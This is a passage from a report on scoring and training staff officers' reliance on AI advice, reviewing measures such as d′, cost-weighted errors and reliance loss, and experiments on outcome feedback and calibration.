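|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
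| B | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 65 |

B and C both accept 75 percent of the advice, yet B makes 20 more correct decisions. Someone who overrides 25 of this aid's answers could make anywhere from 55 to 95 correct decisions, so trainers can't grade people on acceptance rate alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that this range is widest when people accept advice exactly as often as it is right. If the acceptance rate and the advice's accuracy are both 66.7 percent, final accuracy can be anything from 33.3 to 100 percent.

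The number of correct decisions is a better measure, but it can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI model that was right in 75 percent of cases. People overrode 30.5 percent of the advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was right. They made the correct decision about 64 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. Some people saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations.

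| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The fuller display led people to accept more advice, both right and wrong. Because most of the advice was right, this shift in bias was enough to raise accuracy by 5 points.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turn the two acceptance rates into one measure of discrimination (d′) and one of bias (c). They borrow the method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. If H is the share of right advice that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice, then

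d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A negative c means a lean towards accepting advice. Trainee B accepts 87.5 percent of right advice and 25 percent of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of −0.2. Trainee C accepts 75 percent of both, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.7. In the used-car experiment, the fuller display moved c from about −0.3 to −0.6, while d′ rose only from 0.3 to 0.4.

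The formula gives no usable d′ for trainee A, because z has no finite value at 100 percent. This will happen often in short exercises. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts, but this would give A a d′ of about 0.5 even though A showed no discrimination. Trainers should therefore look at the four counts before they trust d′.

### Overrides that replace one error with another

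So far the example has assumed that overriding wrong advice produces the right answer, which is always true on a yes-or-no question. When there are many possible answers, an officer may rightly reject the advice and then make a different mistake.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a language model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had little confidence. When the model was wrong, 61 percent of people adopted a suggestion. Those who did not were right only 28.9 percent of the time. The participants were not experts and some of the questions were extremely hard, so officers working on familiar problems might do much better.

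Let s be the share of B's 15 overrides of wrong advice that end in the right answer. B then gets 70 + 15s answers right, which beats A's 80 only if s is above two-thirds. If s is 28.9 percent, B would do worse than A, who exercised no judgment, by getting about 74 right, six fewer.

Trainers should therefore record whether the officer's replacement answer was right, as well as whether the advice was right. An officer who notices errors but can't correct them still has a useful skill, because they could pass the question to a specialist. An exercise that offers only "accept" and "override" gives no credit for that skill.

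### The trainee's own first answer

When an officer accepts an answer, the record doesn't show whether the officer relied on the aid or would have given the same answer without it. Most researchers deal with this by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, who had people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue with an AI aid, explain that cases in which the first answer matches the advice reveal nothing about reliance. From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

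- Relative AI reliance: when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?
- Relative self-reliance: when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?

Suppose B's first answer matched the aid's in 65 cases, and 60 of those shared answers were right. In the other 35 cases, the aid was right 20 times and B was right 15 times. B kept all 15 right answers but switched to the aid's answer in only 10 of the 20 cases where the aid was right. B's relative self-reliance is 100 percent and relative AI reliance is 50 percent.

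The four-outcome table counted five cases of over-reliance for B. B's first answers show that B would have made the same five mistakes without the aid, and that B's main weakness is keeping a wrong first answer when the aid is right. On yes-or-no questions, the over-reliance and under-reliance rates in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) give the same information as error rates, which for B are 0 of 15 and 10 of 20. *Knowing About Knowing* also reports accuracy for only the cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed, which for B is 25 of 35, or 71 percent.

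Such stubbornness is common. Berger and colleagues re-analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses by dermatologists and judgments about deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80 percent of the time. If P is the person's accuracy alone and M is the AI's, and their errors are independent, then accuracy with advice on yes-or-no questions is

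P × M + P × (1 − M) × (1 − F) + (1 − P) × M × H

where H and F now cover only the cases of disagreement. The three terms are the cases where both are right, where the person rightly resists, and where the person rightly switches. An officer who is right 70 percent of the time alone, has an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, and responds to disagreement as these people did would be right about 75 percent of the time. That is better than working alone but worse than accepting everything.

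Recording trainees' first answers makes them do all the work that the aid was meant to save, so an exercise will cover fewer cases. It also requires them to answer before any advice arrives. But people often work with a language model through many rounds of questions and replies, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. By the time an officer reaches an answer, earlier replies may already have influenced how the officer sees the problem.

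### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting correct decisions treats accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice as equally bad. Suppose the aid advises an officer on whether a flight may use a planned route. If the officer accepts wrong advice, another country turns the flight back, a loss of 10 units. If the officer overrides right advice, the flight makes an unnecessary detour, a loss of 1 unit.

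Here, accepting is the better choice only when 10 × (1 − q) is less than q, where q is the chance that the advice is right. This means q must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

| Trainee | Correct decisions | Cost of wrong advice accepted | Cost of right advice overridden | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 85 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 65 | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Someone who overrides everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

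C now does better than A despite making 15 fewer correct decisions, but both do worse than someone who ignores the aid. The aid is right 80 percent of the time, which is below the threshold, so an officer needs a particular reason to accept any given answer. B seems to have found such reasons, since the advice B accepts is right 93 percent of the time (70 of 75) and the advice B overrides is right 40 percent of the time (10 of 25). B's approach does better than either accepting or overriding everything as long as accepting wrong advice is between two-thirds and 14 times as bad as overriding right advice.

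The threshold also depends on how good the officer's own answers are. An officer who rejects a closed route but picks another closed route still incurs the 10-unit penalty. If the officer finds an open route with probability s after rejecting wrong advice, accepting has the lower expected penalty when q is above 10s / (10s + 1). If the officer is as unreliable as the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment, s is 28.9 percent and the threshold falls to 74 percent. This officer should accept the aid's advice by default, even though a more capable colleague should override the same advice.

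Before the exercise, trainers have to set the penalty for each bad outcome and tell the trainees. Otherwise, an officer may make many detours because they assume that a flight turned back is a disaster, and they would get a low score for that assumption rather than for poor judgment about the aid.

### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide a person's shortfall into a part that comes from accepting too much or too little advice and a part that comes from accepting the wrong cases. They measure how often a person follows the aid only in cases where its answer differs from the person's own. Their method uses four results:

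- Baseline: the result of always following the aid or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- Benchmark: the best expected result from choosing between the two answers case by case, using the information available at the time.
- Constrained benchmark: the best expected result for someone who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the trainee did.
- Actual result: what the trainee achieved.

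The two losses are

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose all three trainees' first answers were the opposite of the aid's in all 100 cases, and both mistakes are equally bad. The aid summarizes short cables well and long ones badly. It is right on 72 of the 75 short cables and 8 of the 25 long ones. An officer who knew this would accept its answers on short cables and override them on long ones, making 72 + 17 = 89 correct decisions. Always following the aid gives 80, so overriding it on long cables adds 9 correct decisions.

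| Trainee | Constrained benchmark | Actual result | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 89 | 85 | 0 | 0.44 |
| C | 89 | 65 | 0 | 2.67 |

A needs to override more often. B and C already override as often as they should, but they need to learn which cases to override. C's loss is greater than 1 because C does worse than the baseline.

This division resembles the split of the Brier score. Reliance loss plays a similar role to calibration error, and discrimination loss measures the discrimination that a trainee could have shown but didn't. But the two methods can classify the same mistake differently. Suppose an officer gives the aid's fuel estimates a 90 percent chance of being right and its route advice 60 percent, but the true figures are reversed. With equal numbers of each, the Brier split shows a large calibration error (0.09) and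 some discrimination (0.02), because the officer has separated two groups that differ. Now suppose the officer accepts all the fuel estimates and overrides all the routes when, given the harm from each kind of error, the opposite would be best. The officer still accepts the right amount of advice overall, so the method of Guo and colleagues shows no reliance loss and counts the whole shortfall as discrimination loss.

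The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done almost nothing to improve their performance.

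In another experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision maker would have gained little by also consulting the participants' answers. Trainers should check for this before an exercise. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, trainees have almost nothing to learn about when to override, and their scores will mostly reflect how willing they are to accept everything.

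The third re-analysis looked at predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's answer from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first may therefore change the behavior that trainers want to measure.

The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. When every case is a different document, a computer can find patterns that fit the answers perfectly but don't hold for new cases. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. With only a few dozen cases, the bounds could be far apart. They also acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and that training aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other kind.

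### Asking how likely the advice is to be right

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how sure the officer was. Trainers can find out by asking for the probability that the advice is right, then score that probability with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The table shows three officers who make B's decisions, accepting the same 75 answers and overriding the same 25, but hold different beliefs about the aid. The last row shows someone who knows only the aid's overall record.

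| Officer | Stated chance that advice is right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% when accepting, 40% when overriding | 0 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Certain | 100% when accepting, 0% when overriding | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.150 |
| Hesitant | 55% when accepting, 45% when overriding | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.218 |
| Knows only the average | 80% always | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

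The three officers each make 85 correct decisions when both mistakes are equally bad, but their decisions would differ if accepting wrong advice were much worse than overriding right advice. With the 91 percent threshold from the flight example, the hesitant officer would override everything. If accepting wrong advice became 20 times as bad as overriding right advice, the threshold would rise to 95 percent and the calibrated officer would override everything too. The certain officer would still accept the same 75 answers, however dangerous an error became.

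Trainers should still record the decision along with the probability. In the re-arrest experiment, people's probabilities did not match their yes-or-no decisions in any consistent way, and Guo and colleagues found that people performed better when they stated probabilities. An officer who gives the advice an 85 percent chance of being right and accepts it, when the threshold for accepting is 91 percent, may understand the aid well. That officer needs practice applying the costs, and more feedback about the aid's errors wouldn't help.

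### How trainees could game the scores

Each of these measures rewards some behavior that requires no judgment about the aid:

| Measure | Easy way to do well | Result in the example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Override any 25 answers | Same rate as B | Don't grade on it |
| Correct decisions | Accept everything | 80 of 100 | Compare with accepting everything |
| Wrong advice accepted | Override everything | None | Also count right advice overridden |
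| Total cost | Override everything | 80 units | Compare with the cheaper of accepting or overriding everything |
| Relative AI reliance | Give wrong first answers on purpose, then switch | Up to 100% | Score the first answers too |
| Relative self-reliance | Never change an answer | 100% | Report both ratios |
| Brier score | Always state the aid's average accuracy | 0.16 | Report discrimination separately |

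Trainees could also copy a confidence figure that the aid displays next to its answer. Copying is sensible if the figure is informative, but it shows nothing about the trainee's own judgment. It may also fail where people most need help. Xu and colleagues found that when a model had to detect deceptive behavior by other AI systems, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix such a figure, because the figure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Trainers could score the aid's confidence figures on the same cases and credit trainees only for improving on them.

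An officer could also get excellent scores on every measure in the table by doing every task by hand and using the aid's answer only as a final check, but this would save no time. A deadline would prevent it, or trainers could deduct a little from the score for each minute of checking, so that officers have to choose which advice to check.

### Advice that is partly right

Most of what a language model writes for a staff is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. The user's response can also be hard to classify as accepting or overriding, as when, in an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, or which parts the user accepts. However, the amount of remaining text is a poor measure of the user's judgment. Correcting one wrong date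 in a cable summary changes almost none of the text but may keep a mission from failing, and an officer can rewrite every sentence for style and still leave the date wrong.

It is better to divide the product into checkable claims. A cable summary might say that a country has closed its airspace to military cargo flights, that the closure starts on March 12, that medical flights are exempt, and that a nearby base remains open. The trainee accepts or corrects each claim, or states how likely it is to be right, and trainers score each answer against the original cable. If only the date is wrong, a trainee who corrects it and accepts the other claims gets full marks, while one who rejects the whole summary has overridden three correct claims to avoid one error.

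How reliable the aid appears depends heavily on whether each claim or each summary is scored. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a summary with ten claims is entirely right only 60 percent of the time. With a threshold of 91 percent, an officer should accept a typical claim but never accept a whole summary without checking it.

Scoring the parts also keeps trainers from treating sound evidence as worthless because the conclusion was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI assistant for fact-checkers that could show search results, selected evidence and an overall verdict. Showing the search results and evidence without the verdict made people more accurate when the assistant's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the evidence may have been useful,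 and perhaps correct, even when the verdict was wrong. They sorted cases only by whether the verdict was right, and note that checking each intermediate step would have measured over-reliance more accurately.

But when trainers divide a summary into claims, they can't score omissions, because a trainee has no claim to mark. The most dangerous mistake in a summary may be a restriction that it leaves out. Trainers would have to list the important points in the original cable first, then check whether the trainee noticed any that were missing from the summary.

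Scoring the parts separately may also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had a model divide problems into smaller tasks, answer them, and refer the ones it was unsure about to people. On the model's least confident questions, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points on factual searches and 25 points on questions about long stories. It did not improve accuracy on the three sets of cases where the question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model had divided each conversation by subject, such as advice about gardening, and none of the smaller tasks involved checking whether the assistant was being deceptive. Similarly, a plan can be bad even if its claims about fuel, roads and timing are all accurate. Trainers therefore need at least one question about the product as a whole, though its answer will usually be harder to establish than a date in a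 cable.

Claims also differ in importance, and several are often wrong for the same reason. If the model misread one paragraph, four claims based on it may all be wrong, but a trainee who catches the misreading has made only one good judgment. Trainers could weight each claim by importance before the exercise and count linked claims as one.

Trainers should probably show trainees the product as ordinary text and divide it into separate claims only when they score it. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, people overrode 41.9 percent of wrong advice without the separate assessments and 35.8 percent with them. A trainee who sees a summary as a list of separate claims might likewise accept more of it than an officer who reads it as ordinary text.

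## Experiments on feedback and reliance on AI advice

People who practice with an AI aid and see the right answers can learn how often the aid is right overall and which of its answers to doubt. In the earlier example, the aid summarized short cables well and long ones badly, and an officer who knew this made 89 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 80. A test report could give officers the aid's overall accuracy without any training, so scored exercises are worthwhile mainly if they improve judgments about individual answers. Most of the experiments on feedback, however, show people learning an aid's overall accuracy.

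### Learning an aid's track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with conversational advisors, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence in each. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure the effect of this record.

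The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because students were randomly assigned to learn or not learn the right answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer at the end.

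| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the helpful model far more often than the unhelpful one. Without it, they did not reliably distinguish a model that had been right four times from one that had been wrong four times (the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance). Two earlier experiments had found the same pattern on questions that students were unsure about. With feedback, students accepted the model's answer 95 percent of the time after a helpful record and 61 percent after an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent.

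The model's last piece of advice in the third experiment was always wrong, so every figure in the table is a rate of over-reliance. Students who had seen four good answers confirmed gave up a correct belief 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for students who had received equally good advice without confirmation. Jones and colleagues did not test the difference between these two figures, but with about 50 students in each group it is roughly three standard errors. Feedback on four correct answers taught students that the model was reliable but could not show them where it would fail, which made them more likely to follow its wrong advice.

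In the first experiment, the last piece of advice was right for about half of the 123 students, which makes it possible to check for discrimination between right and wrong advice. The students adopted right advice 76 percent of the time and wrong advice 82 percent of the time, a d′ of about −0.2, so they could not tell the two apart even after feedback on four conversations. The fourth experiment used a newer model and adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. They adopted the model's advice 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.4, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

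When people resisted false claims, they seem to have drawn on their own knowledge. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues looked at conversations in which the model's earlier record could not explain the result. Among people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer, the model was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among those who were 90 percent confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it was right. It was also more persuasive when right in the first conversation, before anyone had received feedback.

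Reliance on the models was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, people deferred to the model in 83 percent of disagreements in their first conversations, and to human advisors in 50 percent. By the last conversation, they deferred to the model in 90 percent of disagreements if its earlier advice had been helpful and 55 percent if half of that advice had been wrong. Feedback can therefore correct people's trust in a poor aid, but with a good one it will mostly confirm their habit of accepting advice.

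Feedback can also make people accept more advice without making them much more accurate. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments asking 1,511 online workers how likely couples who met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. Participants made 12 predictions alone, then revised them after seeing the predictions of an AI that was right about 79 percent of the time. About half the participants learned what the couple had done after each revision.

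The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. For example, someone who starts at 40 percent, sees the AI's prediction of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved halfway. Feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment. The reduction in the other was only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

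This happened partly because feedback made people's responses more erratic. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8 to 21 percent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 percent. People were especially likely to go against the AI after following it when their own first prediction would have been better. They treated one bad result as a reason to reject the next piece of advice, although that result carried almost no information about the next couple.

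### Learning which answers to doubt

The clearest evidence that people can learn to tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). In the study, 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. Most participants finished in about nine minutes, including the instructions.

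The two colors had equal numbers of dots, so nobody could check the answer by looking. The AI was right half of the time, so knowing its overall accuracy did not help either. Participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. This relationship differed among four groups, and the second column shows the confidence level at which the AI's answers changed from mostly wrong to mostly right.

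| AI's stated confidence | Best cut-off | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low confidence meant right) | 50% | 42% | 69% |

In the group with the overconfident AI, people initially accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19 percent of its wrong answers and 92 percent of its right ones (a d′ of about 2.3). They had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than more reluctant to accept its advice overall.

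Martin and Mandel's participants had received similar automatic feedback on their own answers and did not become better calibrated. One likely reason for the difference is that people can see an AI's confidence as a number, while they have only a vague sense of their own. The AI's stated confidence was also an unusually strong signal. The design implies that answers in the standard group with a stated confidence of 60 percent were right about 96 percent of the time. Someone who used the figures perfectly could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly.

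### How the learning worked

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which each person has two quantities. One is baseline trust (b), a general tendency to believe the AI. The other is sensitivity to confidence (w), which describes how much the person's belief changes when the AI states a higher or lower figure. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into about 2.2 and 10 percent into about −2.2. Each trial has four steps:

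1. The AI states its confidence c, and the person forms a belief v that it is right: log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c).
2. The person learns the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v.
3. Baseline trust changes by a fraction of that error: new b = b + α × (g − v).
4. Sensitivity changes too, by more when the AI's confidence was far from 50 percent: new w = w + β × (g − v) × log-odds(c).

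The learning rates α and β differ from person to person, and also depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts with the average values for baseline trust (b = 0.6) and sensitivity (w = 0.69). When the AI states 90 percent, this person believes it with 89 percent probability. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. After errors, this group's average learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The AI then states 90 percent again and is right. After correct answers, the average rates were 0.29 and 0.55, so b rises to 0.24 and w to 0.81.

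| Person's belief that the AI is right | When it states 90% | When it states 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 89% | 65% |
| After one confident error | 82% | 55% |
| After one confident success | 88% | 56% |

After these two trials, the person believes confident answers almost as much as before but doubts the others more. A change in b alone is a bias shift, because it moves belief in every answer in the same direction. A rise in w helps the person distinguish answers that deserve belief from those that don't.

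By the last trial, average baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. At these values, people expected the AI to be right only when it stated confidence above about 66 percent, still below the best cut-off of 75 percent. The learning model correctly predicted 75 percent of individual judgments. It describes the pattern of learning well, but this doesn't prove that people's minds follow its steps.

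People in the reversed group were the least likely to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials right, which was true of 44 percent of the reversed group and fewer than 15 percent of each of the others. The classification is rough, since someone who guessed on every trial would have about a 13 percent chance of being counted as a learner. Successful learners in the reversed group ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a sign that the answer was wrong. Non-learners ended at about zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the answer was right but had not learned that it meant the opposite.

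Officers could face a milder version of this problem. If an AI aid writes most fluently about subjects it has little information on, some officers may learn to ignore fluency without ever learning to treat it as a reason to check the aid's advice.

### When the cue is missing

Language models usually give officers paragraphs of text, without a reliable number to sort them by. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), an experiment funded by the Army Research Office, suggests how much this matters. In it, 272 online workers judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each decision whether it was right. Four groups had help from an AI that was right in 80 percent of cases.

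| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Accepting every AI answer would have given 80 percent accuracy. The groups that saw only the AI's answer or its overall accuracy did no better, despite feedback on up to 50 cases. Only the two groups with information about individual cases did significantly better than people without AI, by three to five points.

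The case-level figures also misled people at times. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the figure was wrongly reassuring for four of the AI's eight errors. People who saw the figures accepted those four errors more often than people who saw only the AI's answer, and accepted the other four less often. They had learned to use the figure, so its accuracy limited how well they could spot errors.

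Because everyone received feedback, Behzad and colleagues can't show how much it contributed. They also recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the others. Still, the results fit those of Stone and Opel, whose students became better at sorting artworks only after a lecture on what to look for. Officers may need someone to point out a sign of error before feedback can teach them how much weight to give it.

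### Beliefs that don't move

Feedback can also fail earlier, if people see the results but don't revise their view of the AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one AI assistant for three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, people chose to rely on the AI or answer themselves, saw the right answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

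The researchers compared these statements with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a belief should change given new evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 70 percent, held as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one error, the belief should fall to 7/11, or 64 percent. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires, which in this case would leave them at 67 percent.

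Even perfect updating would be slow. After ten grammar trials with three right answers, this person would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 10/20, or 50 percent, if they followed Bayes' rule. If they updated by half as much, their estimate would be 60 percent, double the assistant's true accuracy.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which seems too strict, because a model that handles one task badly may well be weaker at others, and nobody had told participants that the three accuracies were unrelated. Carry-over would still be a problem for a staff that uses one model for many jobs, because an officer who has seen it summarize cables well may trust its fuel estimates too much.

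In a second paper, *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that the average combined two very different responses. After 67 percent of trials, people did not change their stated belief. When they did change it, the change was close to the size Bayes' rule required, although looking only at the changes makes people seem more responsive than they were. Participants who never changed their stated belief had seen results as surprising as the others had, but by the end of a task their beliefs were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

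Some of these people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. Biswas and colleagues can't distinguish this from a real failure to learn. They suggest testing summaries of the AI's performance over many trials, which resemble the performance feedback used in calibration training. These summaries could reveal a gradual pattern to people who dismiss each error as an exception.

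People may come to distrust an AI model's advice and still follow it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had received feedback on the unhelpful model rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although they had just adopted its answer 61 percent of the time. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students noticed that the unhelpful model had made more errors than the helpful one, yet relied on both equally. A trainer who only asked officers what they thought of an aid could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had learned to be careful with it.

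### Feedback across 74 studies

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed 74 studies from an earlier review. That review had found that people with AI help did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The typical study lasted one session and had 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies included conditions in which people learned the right answers.

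The table gives the average difference in performance between the person with AI help and either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

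The estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34 across all conditions and 0.60 when the AI explained its answers. Without explanations, feedback had no detectable effect. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check them. For example, an explanation might show which details the AI used, and people could then learn from the results which of those details tend to lead to wrong answers.

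The comparison is correlational because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks, better explanations or cases where people and AI have different strengths, any of which could raise performance. The pattern held when the analysis controlled for other study features, such as the type of task, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results.

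Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, and found no significant evidence that either made the other more useful. Their test was limited because it counted only ten predictions per person and used bar charts of the AI's most important variables as explanations. But among these studies, it is the only direct test of the combination that looks promising in the re-analysis.

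The re-analysis also does not show what people learned. If the AI is better than the person, someone who learns to accept all its advice will raise the difference from a negative number to zero. To get above zero, people have to choose well between the AI's answers and their own in individual cases. The estimate for feedback with explanations is positive, but its interval includes zero, so a better understanding of the AI's overall accuracy could account for much of the improvement. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on every trial and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

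### Confidence in one's own answers

An officer who disagrees with an AI aid has to judge both the aid's reliability and their own. Suppose an officer is right on 70 percent of yes-no questions, the aid is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 38 questions out of 100, and the aid will be right on 24 of those, or 63 percent. If the officer knows the aid's accuracy but believes their own is 90 percent, they will calculate that the aid is right in only 31 percent of disagreements. They will then keep their own answers and get 70 questions right instead of 80.

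Biswas and colleagues found that participants delegated fewer decisions to the AI when they were more confident in themselves, even after accounting for their beliefs about the AI. But people's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Correcting people's confidence in themselves may therefore improve their reliance on AI. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways to calibrate this confidence, then tested the effect on decisions made with AI help. People who received calibration performed better with the AI than people who did not, and relied on it more rationally in some respects. By contrast, the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing*, which tried to correct people's view of their own ability, had no overall benefit.

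This is the most direct use of the methods developed in forecasting. For an overconfident officer, even a general shift towards less confidence could fix the mistake in the example.

### Students, online workers and staff officers

None of these experiments involved military staff. The students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues averaged about 21 years old and had no financial incentive to answer correctly. Li and Steyvers paid a bonus of one cent per correct judgment.

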